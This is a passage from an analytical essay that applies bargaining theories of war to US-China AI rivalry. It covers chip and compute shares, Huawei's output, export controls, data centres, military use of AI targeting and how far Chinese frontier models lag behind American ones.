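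| A certain fall to 0.4, at 0.05 a year for four years | 0.5 |
| A certain fall to 0.4, at 0.02 a year for ten years | War never pays |

A 25% chance of the larger fall has the same effect as the certain smaller fall, because both lower the state's expected chance of winning by 0.05. If the larger fall is less than about 22% likely, war isn't worth fighting even if it costs nothing. Above that, the threshold rises quickly at first, and at 50% it is already more than four-fifths of its level when the fall is certain. So in this example, war can tempt leaders who aren't sure of a deep decline.

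The last two rows show the effect of speed. The state ends up equally weak whether it declines over one year, four or ten, but over ten years it never has a reason to fight. It loses only a little bargaining power each year, and the rival can compensate for that by conceding most of that year's revenue. When the whole loss comes at once, a single year's revenue is too little to compensate for it.

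Powell (2006) generalizes this result in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the change from one period to the next exceeds what the two sides save by not fighting (the bargaining surplus). Powell argues that the same condition underlies preemptive wars and wars over territory that makes its holder stronger, such as the Golan Heights.

Powell's model makes war depend on the speed of decline, whereas Copeland's theory looks at whether decline is deep and inevitable and does not make speed a separate condition. If Powell is right, a great power could decline deeply and inevitably over half a century without war ever being the better choice. Russia's gradual industrial growth would then have been a weak reason for Germany to fight in 1914, and Russia's three-year army programme a much stronger one.

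### Remedies short of war

The 25% example concerns how likely a decline is, not whether it is inevitable. In the basic model the declining state can only fight or wait, so any decline that comes is inevitable by construction. With a certain fall to 0.4 and a war that costs 2, fighting is worth 4 and waiting at most 2.8. If the state could also spend 0.5 this year on a reform that kept its chance of winning at 0.6, and still received this year's revenue, reform would be worth 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, slightly more than war. The decline is just as deep, and just as certain if the state does nothing, but the reform costs little enough to remove the reason to fight.

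The declining state can also try to slow its rival down. Liu and Wen cite the political scientist Peter Schram, who found that low-level conflict can solve the commitment problem if it slows the shift in power enough. Such conflict resembles the hard-line policies that Copeland expects from states facing an oscillation. These policies risk escalation, which the simple model does not include.

Powell points out that a remedy can also become too expensive. A state that must keep large forces indefinitely to deter an attack may prefer one war that could remove the threat, if it expects the war to cost less than decades of military spending. This reason for war is separate from the commitment problem and could apply even if power were not shifting. But it is relevant to Copeland's case of a state with a strong army and an inferior base, because that state's arms bill grows whenever its rival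 spends more.

The rising state can also act to avoid being attacked while it is weak. Fearon notes that it may gain by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that won territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

Liu and Wen add that a rising power can reduce what a declining power stands to gain from a conflict. In their model of trade wars, it does this by keeping some trade barriers, which shrink the market that the declining power could win. They apply the model to China. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, its barriers gave the United States little to gain from a trade war. Afterwards trade grew enormously, power kept shifting towards China, and in 2018 the United States launched a trade war. The timing fits the model, but American domestic politics also contributed to the 2018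 tariffs, and one case isn't enough to separate that influence from the effect of the barriers.

### What the declining state fears

Fearon and Copeland also disagree about what a declining state fears. In Copeland's theory, declining states worry about survival because they can't know what a stronger rival will want in twenty years. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's aims perfectly and neither is especially greedy. The declining state attacks because it dislikes the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

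In Fearon's account of the outbreak of war in 1914, a stronger Russia would have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans even if it had never attacked. Austrian and German leaders feared that this policy would break up Austria-Hungary, a multinational empire with many Slav subjects. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so it wasn't worth proposing.

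Fearon does not think this logic produced the war by itself. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fear of Russian growth made them much more willing to risk war, and other causes, including each side's poor information about what the others would do, turned that risk into war. This claim is more modest than Copeland's and fits better with the long disagreement among historians.

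### What the model leaves out

Leaders in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they value a 60% chance of winning 10 as much as a certain 6. Cautious leaders would value the gamble at less than 6, so they would accept worse terms to avoid war. But leaders who think their present position is rightfully theirs may see any decline as a loss. Henripin mentions prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people care more about losses than about equal gains. On that view, a leader who would never start a war to gain something new might still gamble on one to avoid a loss.

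Another assumption is that the states can divide the stake into shares of any size. Henripin doubts that a dominant power could divide control of the international order this way, and warns that each concession makes the challenger stronger. Powell argues that the two sides could settle even an indivisible prize peacefully by drawing lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war and none of the destruction. But nothing would force the loser to honour the result, so indivisibility is a commitment problem as well.

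In the model, the winner also keeps the prize forever. Germany's defeat in 1918 protected its enemies for about twenty years. If the gains from victory last only two decades, going to war to prevent a decline is worth much less than these figures imply. The model also has only two states, so it leaves out allies.

Both states in the model also agree about which of them is declining, but the European powers did not agree about this in 1914. *Better Now Than Later* (Snyder 2014) starts from the puzzle that all the great powers of continental Europe saw that year as a favourable moment for war. If Germany was losing ground to Russia, Russia should have wanted to wait. Snyder takes this as evidence that rationalist explanations and the bargaining theory of war have limits. It is a problem for Copeland too, since his theory also assumes that rising states can see that they gain by waiting.

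Finally, the fixed cost *c* poorly represents a war that could destroy the prize. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize instead. Even if both states care almost as much about the future as the present, the declining state gains from war only when its chance of winning will otherwise fall by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). A war that destroys a tenth of the prize could be worth fighting to prevent a fall of just over 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, the fall would have to exceed 100 points, so no decline is deep enough to justify it, and a large nuclear war would destroy far more than half.

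## Chips and compute: output, capital or potential?

Computing hardware is the easiest part of an AI lead to count. Chips have prices, customs officers record them at borders, and the data centres that hold them are visible in satellite images. But "compute" can mean the chips a company sells in a year, the data centres already running, the ability to design and make more chips, or access to chips made by somebody else. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's most advanced chips but runs few of them, while some Gulf states that make none are buying them on a huge scale.

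### Four meanings of compute

A chip sold in 2026 counts as economic power because it is part of that year's output, but that output is often divided among several countries. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. Each country's GDP includes only its own part of the work. When a company in Texas buys a finished server from abroad, the purchase counts as American investment, but statisticians subtract it from GDP as an import. Investment in data centres, AI hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according to *AI data centers*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A good part of that money paid for work in Asia.

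A running data centre is capital, like a factory. It counts toward economic power through the code, search results and advertisements it helps produce, and any idle capacity is potential power. It is also military power if the armed forces use it or have prepared to do so.

The capacity to design and make chips is mostly potential power. Apart from current sales, it consists of what a country could make later: chips still being designed, unfinished production lines, and engineers who can improve the manufacturing process. Some of this can become output quickly, though a better manufacturing process takes years to develop. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it.

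Access to foreign chips fits none of the three categories, because it depends on another state's decisions. Copeland's later work on trade can account for it, because leaders in that theory act on whether they expect access to continue. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) describes the supplier's side using the British scholar Susan Strange's term "structural power", the ability to set the conditions under which others must act. The United States can refuse export licences for Nvidia's chips, but it also depends on TSMC, which in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

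| Meaning of compute | Kind of power | Time before a military could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold this year | Economic | Weeks or months, for installation |
| Data centres in operation | Economic if busy, potential if idle, military if forces use them or have prepared to | None, if forces use them already; otherwise days to months |
| Capacity to design and make chips | Economic for current sales, potential for the rest | Months for more chips, years for a better process |
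| Access to foreign chips | None of the state's own | Depends on the supplier |

### How much compute each country has

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

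Total 8-bit compute measures what chips could do in theory. It ignores memory, the connections between chips and software quality, all of which affect how much work gets done. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

The latest national shares come from customs records and Epoch AI's estimate of China's domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The technology writer Dan Wang also puts the ratio at about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026) uses nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* The difference between seven and nine is small for this field. Such estimates can differ simply because some analysts count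 chips by location and others by owner, and American companies own many data centres abroad.

The American figure in the ratio is fairly reliable. Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's shipments from its reported quarterly revenue and the estimated price of each type of chip. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025.

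The estimate for China is much less certain, because smuggled chips go unreported. In a separate study of smuggling, Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, which implies a Chinese stock of about 2 million and a world stock of about 22 million. China's share would be about 7% using the low figure for smuggling and near 13% using the high one. Even if China's share were 13%, the United States would have more than five times as much compute.

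Other ways of counting give very different results. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts only the Chinese computing clusters that researchers have verified, and its staff warn that the result should be treated as a lower bound. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their building-by-building survey gives China more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States, a ratio of only 2.3 to one. But these totals include the ordinary servers that handle email and payments, and a megawatt of old chips counts the same as a megawatt of new ones.

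### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so the gap in compute is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% using the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the bottom of the one for Nvidia.

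An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory layers that feed data to the processor, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI therefore based its estimate on how many Ascend chips each source of memory could support. The estimate includes 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that China can make, 430,000 with foreign memory from a stockpile or from smuggling in 2025, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The total matches the 1.5 million that Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites.

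The chips that use the stockpile are an older model, the 910C, which rates about 0.76 of an H100. The new model, the 950, rates only about half an H100. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer whose less mature process spoils more of the large ones. This is probably why Huawei made the 950 smaller. Given these ratings and the memory sources, about two-fifths of Huawei's compute output in 2026 relies on foreign memory that it will struggle to replace. Part of China's apparent economic power therefore depends on what remains of the supplies it acquired when it had more access to foreign technology.

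Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia may make nearly a hundred million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese producers could supply, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

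These are forecasts for an industry that often changes its plans. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its chips in September 2026. The gap also depends on the measure used. Memory bandwidth limits many of the tasks involved in running a model, and by that measure Huawei's 2028 output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%. The comparison also leaves out other companies on both sides. China has several smaller chip designers, but including all companies would probably widen the gap, because Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

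### The data centre at Horinger

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much inference these numbers require. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution satellite images of the site's three zones. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so they looked for cooling equipment on the roofs. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers and are unlikely to hold many powerful chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have rows of cooling towers. From the number, size and type of the cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated that those four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

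Cottier and Bye also had to work out which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have coloured "ghosts" around them, which means the blades were turning. They judged that three of the four buildings were running and expected the last to start up in December 2026.

Satellite images can't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. They estimated that there were about 105,000 of the 910C model and 8,000 of an older one. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

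Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, though two others probably match or slightly exceed it. It has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The range is 3% to 12%, allowing for uncertainty in the figure for Horinger but not in the one for Colossus 2.

Chip quality explains part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's working power at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's at about 946. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power and gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt. China could close the difference in power, but not in chip quality, by building more halls.

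Epoch AI expects China's Horinger site to grow by nearly three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. But the compute at the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that continues from Colossus 2's present size, Horinger will fall from 7% of the largest site's compute to about 3% over the same period. One site is a poor guide to a national total, because Horinger holds less than a twentieth of China's AI compute and the country can spread its chips over many places.

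### Do export controls slow China down?

The United States began its broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. It tightened them in 2023 and 2024, and in December 2024 added limits on high-bandwidth memory. The controls on equipment keep the most advanced printing machines out of China. Epoch AI expects that to hold SMIC to chips of roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC plans to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028. (Smaller numbers mean denser circuits.)

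The rules on finished chips have since loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for chips up to that level. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips. An H200 has the processing power of an H100 with more memory, so a million of them would provide more computing power than everything Huawei makes in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

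Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own industry sooner, and there is evidence for this. Official exports of an earlier Nvidia chip to China paused after Washington tightened the rules. Huawei then overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes Chinese designers turning to specialised chips that are cheaper to make with the equipment they have. Epoch AI, using figures from SemiAnalysis, projects that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will grow from 5,000 high-bandwidth memory wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

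Software may matter as much in the long run. Nvidia gained its software advantage by spending years fixing problems that demanding customers complained about. Chinese AI companies that can't get Nvidia chips will bring their problems to Huawei instead. Huawei's software is still weak, though. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia.

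The controls seem to have given Huawei customers while depriving it of the means to supply them. Huawei's sales in China would almost certainly be lower if Nvidia could sell there freely, but China would have more compute. Nobody can say how much of the effort at CXMT and SMIC would have happened without the controls, since Beijing set out to reduce its dependence on foreign chips years before 2022. The controls hold down China's economic power in AI during this decade. They may also speed up the conversion of its potential into actual power, in which case China will benefit mostly after 2030.

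Smuggling weakens both effects, as does Chinese companies' ability to rent foreign chips over the internet. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote access at a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to enforce its rules, Washington would need something like the checks banks run on their customers.

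### Requisitioned, foreign and ageing chips

A government at war could take over civilian data centres. This is easier than converting a car factory, because the chips that recommend videos can also analyse radar images. It would still take time to load the military's models and data, connect the building to secure networks and decide which employees to trust. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes measuring this delay as Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose and the moment the capacity is online.

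By that measure, a data centre that the armed forces could use within days, because they have rehearsed doing so, counts as military power, like China's tank-carrying ferries. One that they would need half a year to start using counts only as economic power. No government publishes its latency, so a country's military compute is largely unknown even when its total compute is known.

Parrack acknowledges one objection to his own argument, that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. The United States has a 72% share of compute and China has 10%, so the United States would have to pool about 14% of its compute to match all of China's. Concentrated ownership would make this easier, since five American companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. But their shareholders and foreign customers could object, the companies could go to court, and the civilian economy would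 lose the work those chips had been doing.

When a company runs a data centre abroad, its home country and the host can each claim part of it as economic power in peacetime. If an American company runs one in Saudi Arabia, for example, Saudi GDP includes the data centre's production and American GNP includes the company's profits. In a war, the host government could cut off the electricity or send in soldiers, and an enemy's missiles might reach the site more easily than one in Tennessee. It is therefore safer not to count such a site towards American military power unless the host is a firm ally.

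A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia or Singapore is in a still weaker position. It gets useful work out of them, which may include a model it can keep, but the owner can end the contract within hours. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that neither the location nor the ownership of a machine determines who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent most of the compute they use.

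A stock of AI chips loses much of its value within a few years, mainly because better chips arrive, whereas a steel mill can serve for decades. Nvidia says its Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the generation before. An owner who is short of power will therefore want to replace working chips long before they fail. GDP does not reflect this loss of value. It is a gross figure, with no deduction for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, so a billion dollars spent on chips adds as much to it as a billion spent on a railway.

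If a country stops acquiring chips, its share of the world's computing power can shrink quickly, even if it keeps all the chips it has. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total stock will grow at about the same rate, and a country with 10% of it that stopped acquiring chips would have 4% a year later and 1.6% after two years.

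### Is compute a decisive resource?

Pruet and colleagues ask whether computing capacity is becoming a decisive resource for national power. They put the question in testable form by asking whether a country with ten times the AI compute of its adversary would make scientific discoveries decisively faster.

The largest models of early 2026 used more than ten billion times as much compute in training as the largest of 2010, and models improved steadily over that period. Since 2024, models have also done better on hard problems when developers let them work for longer before answering, so extra compute now improves results after training too. A model that gets better at mathematics usually gets better at coding and writing, so the first country to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many.

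Parrack argues more directly that as AI systems become able to do the work of researchers, analysts and programmers, a country can turn compute into labour. A country with nine times the chips can run more experiments on AI itself and more AI workers in its economy and, if it has to, in its armed forces. On this view compute is a little like population in Copeland's scheme, except that a new chip can be put to work in only a few months.

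OpenAI buys enormous amounts of compute and stands to gain if governments see it as vital, which is a reason to read its paper with some care. But the paper also acknowledges that a country could invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than one that spent its money elsewhere. Several of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought that adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

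Compute matters only through what people do with it, and they use much of America's for ordinary purposes. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, concludes that most of it probably does not go to the leading developers. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips to decide which posts and advertisements to show people. This use adds to economic power because it earns a great deal of money, but it is weak evidence of how the United States would perform in a war with China.

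Returns to compute may also diminish. If the speed of research rose in proportion to compute, a tenfold advantage would make research ten times as fast. If it rose with the square root of compute, research would be 3.2 times as fast, and with the fifth root, only 1.6 times. The relation probably differs between fields. More compute would probably speed up mathematics, which requires little besides thought, more than chemistry, where researchers have to wait for reactions to finish.

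The other common objection, which people often overstate, is that algorithms are becoming more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's current results in a little over two years. For a task with a definite end, such as designing a particular missile, the tenfold lead therefore puts the leader only about two years ahead. But the leader can use the better methods too. In a contest where each side has to outdo the other, such as finding flaws in software before an enemy does, it still has ten times as much compute for every attempt. More efficient algorithms reduce that advantage only if the country with less compute invents them and keeps them secret.

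Pruet and colleagues argue that the side that is behind has little reason to attack if AI abilities improve gradually as compute grows, because it loses little by waiting another year. It has much more reason if abilities jump at some threshold, because the leader might then gain a decisive advantage almost at once. This is Powell's result about speed, applied to chips instead of armies. Systems with extraordinary ability in a few areas fall in between, and Pruet and colleagues give hacking as an example.

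### A loss in the base or an oscillation?

If investors lost confidence and American companies stopped buying chips for a year while everyone else kept buying, the American share of the world's compute would fall steeply. But when sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the compute ever sold, so a country that could still get new chips could recover most of its position almost as fast as it lost it. This loss would be an oscillation, much like Britain falling behind in battleships for a year.

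Losing the lead in designing and making chips would weaken the United States' power base. If Chinese companies could make chips as good as Nvidia's in the same numbers, no American purchasing programme would restore that lead. Even Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030 falls far short of this.

Taiwan is a difficult case because the American lead in compute depends on factories there, about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast. If a war or blockade stopped TSMC's production, the supply of new chips could collapse within months, but the existing stock would remain. On the figures above, the United States will have at least 30 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China between 4 and 5 million. If China made a million a year, it would need more than 25 years to catch up. It would need about two years if it made 15 million a year, which is possible by 2030 only if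 its memory industry does very well. The United States would therefore probably have several years to build its own plants, and TSMC already runs one in Arizona. China would also suffer, and Epoch AI judges it 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

Chinese leaders have more cause to see a compute gap as deep. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, its stockpile of foreign memory is expected to run out in 2026, and the equipment it most needs comes from a single Dutch company that can't sell it to China. China's share could shrink for years even while its production grows. But much of the gap results from American policy, which Washington loosened in January 2026. As long as Beijing thinks it can get more chips by bargaining, buying or renting, it has remedies that would do it far less harm than a war.

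## Frontier models: weapons, products or knowledge?

A government that takes over a data centre still needs a good model to run on it. Models are harder to classify than chips because the kind of power a model provides depends almost entirely on who uses it and for what. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

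When those organisations checked their own products with Mythos, its work counted towards economic power. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence. The same model would be military power if a state's military hackers had it and had practised with it. For the rest of the economy, Mythos was potential power because it worked but added nothing to what most companies produced.

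A model that anyone can buy may be potential power too, if its customers have not yet worked out how to use it. Pruet and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that America's AI chips could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. They thought AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use so much output.

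Developers also know how to make the next model. They have training methods and datasets, and they know which experiments failed. This knowledge is potential power, and it outlasts any particular model.

### Models in hacking and war

The best public evidence of what a frontier model could do for an armed force concerns hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a working way to use that flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

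Mythos was less clearly a big advance in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that experts had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

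Armed forces already use AI to choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces used Maven, Palantir software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

People disagree about how far AI was to blame. Press reports citing American officials point to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to a September report in Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude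 had played in that strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

The figure of a thousand targets in a day measures speed, but not whether they were the right targets or whether hitting them helped to win the war. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that the United States lost the war, which it should have won, because it had too few cheap drones and too few defences against them. China will make an estimated 8 to 15 million drones this year, many of them presumably for civilians, while the Pentagon planned for 300,000 military drones by 2027.

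A RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, supports part of that argument. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the American military to look for ways of using AI that rely on large numbers, deception, resilience to hacking and "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

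The advice about numbers comes partly from a mathematical model of the First World War era, which ScienceBlog describes in its account of the study. In the usual version, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. If one side has 900 cheap drones and the other has 300 better ones, each of the better drones must be nine times as effective for the two sides to be equal. The rule assumes that every drone can reach the fight, which is often false over an ocean. But to the extent that it holds, AI that can fly drones without pilots increases the military value of factories, and China has more factories. An American lead of some months in frontier models would then offset only part of a Chinese lead in production.

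### Revenue and productivity

Revenue is the simplest measure of a model's contribution to economic power, and on revenue the American lead is huge. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion. By July 2026 investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so they were paying almost entirely for what it might earn later.

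Revenue understates the use of Chinese models because many of them have open weights. If a hospital in India runs one on its own machines, the developer may earn nothing and China's GDP does not change, but the hospital gets more done. An American company that runs the same model adds to American output. Cheap models can still hurt American developers by taking their customers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, placed above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking in July and cost 40% less.

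The larger economic effect is on the companies that use models. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports productivity gains of 14% to 50% in particular kinds of work. If a tenth of the American economy became 14% more productive and the rest did not change, output would rise by 1.4%, or about $450 billion a year.

A country's economic gains from AI increase its relative power only to the extent that rivals can't match them. A Chinese insurer using a model six months older may save nearly as much on paperwork as an American one using the latest. The economic value of a lead in models is therefore only what the best model adds beyond the next-best, which is probably small for much ordinary office work.

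### Copying, theft and open weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them as easily as a film, whereas a rival that wants a copy of a steel mill has to build one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would fit on a portable hard drive. Running it for millions of users would still take a great many chips.

Stealing a model by copying it, unlike stealing a warship, leaves the owner with the original. The owner's military and economic power are unchanged and only its *relative* position worsens, and it may not find out for years. The weights also don't include the knowledge of how the developer made them, so once the stolen model is no longer competitive, the thief has to steal another or learn to build one.

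A company can also imitate a model without stealing anything, through what developers call distillation: it asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *On Kimi K3*, the writer thezvi judges that model "somewhat distilled". DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that by late July the Trump administration was threatening action over Chinese models amid accusations of intellectual property theft.

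Imitation works best for abilities that a model shows to ordinary customers. Moonshot could not have queried Mythos, since Anthropic had not put it on general sale. The British and American governments' testing institutes found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven abilities. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into coding and chat.

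A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI set for it. An open model can therefore add to the military power of any state that has the chips and people to use it, and adds least to the *relative* power of the country that published it.

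Models also go out of date much faster than weapons or factories. A destroyer can serve for more than thirty years. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 in April, and then Opus 4.8, which it replaced as its flagship with Claude Fable 5 in June. The older models did not get worse, so a bank could keep using one to check loan applications. But a model used against an opponent with a newer one, for example to defend a network, loses much of its value within months.

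### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most careful tests in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. To measure this gap, evaluators test many models on the same tasks, give each model a single score, and find when American models reached the Chinese model's current score.

CAISI (2026) adapted its scoring method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is:

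*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 400 extra points of ability multiply its odds of success by ten. In CAISI's spring tests, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time. The DeepSeek model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

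Epoch AI uses a different index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. The first American model to score higher than that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

That result is imprecise, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the range it would score below GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and at the top it would beat GPT-5.4 Pro, which was six weeks old and scored 157.7. These comparisons probably overstate the uncertainty, because the ranges for American models are skewed upwards too.

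Other evaluators get broadly similar figures. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only hacking, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In September the software organisation Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

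| Evaluator | Models behind the frontier | What the figure covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
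| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 on average |
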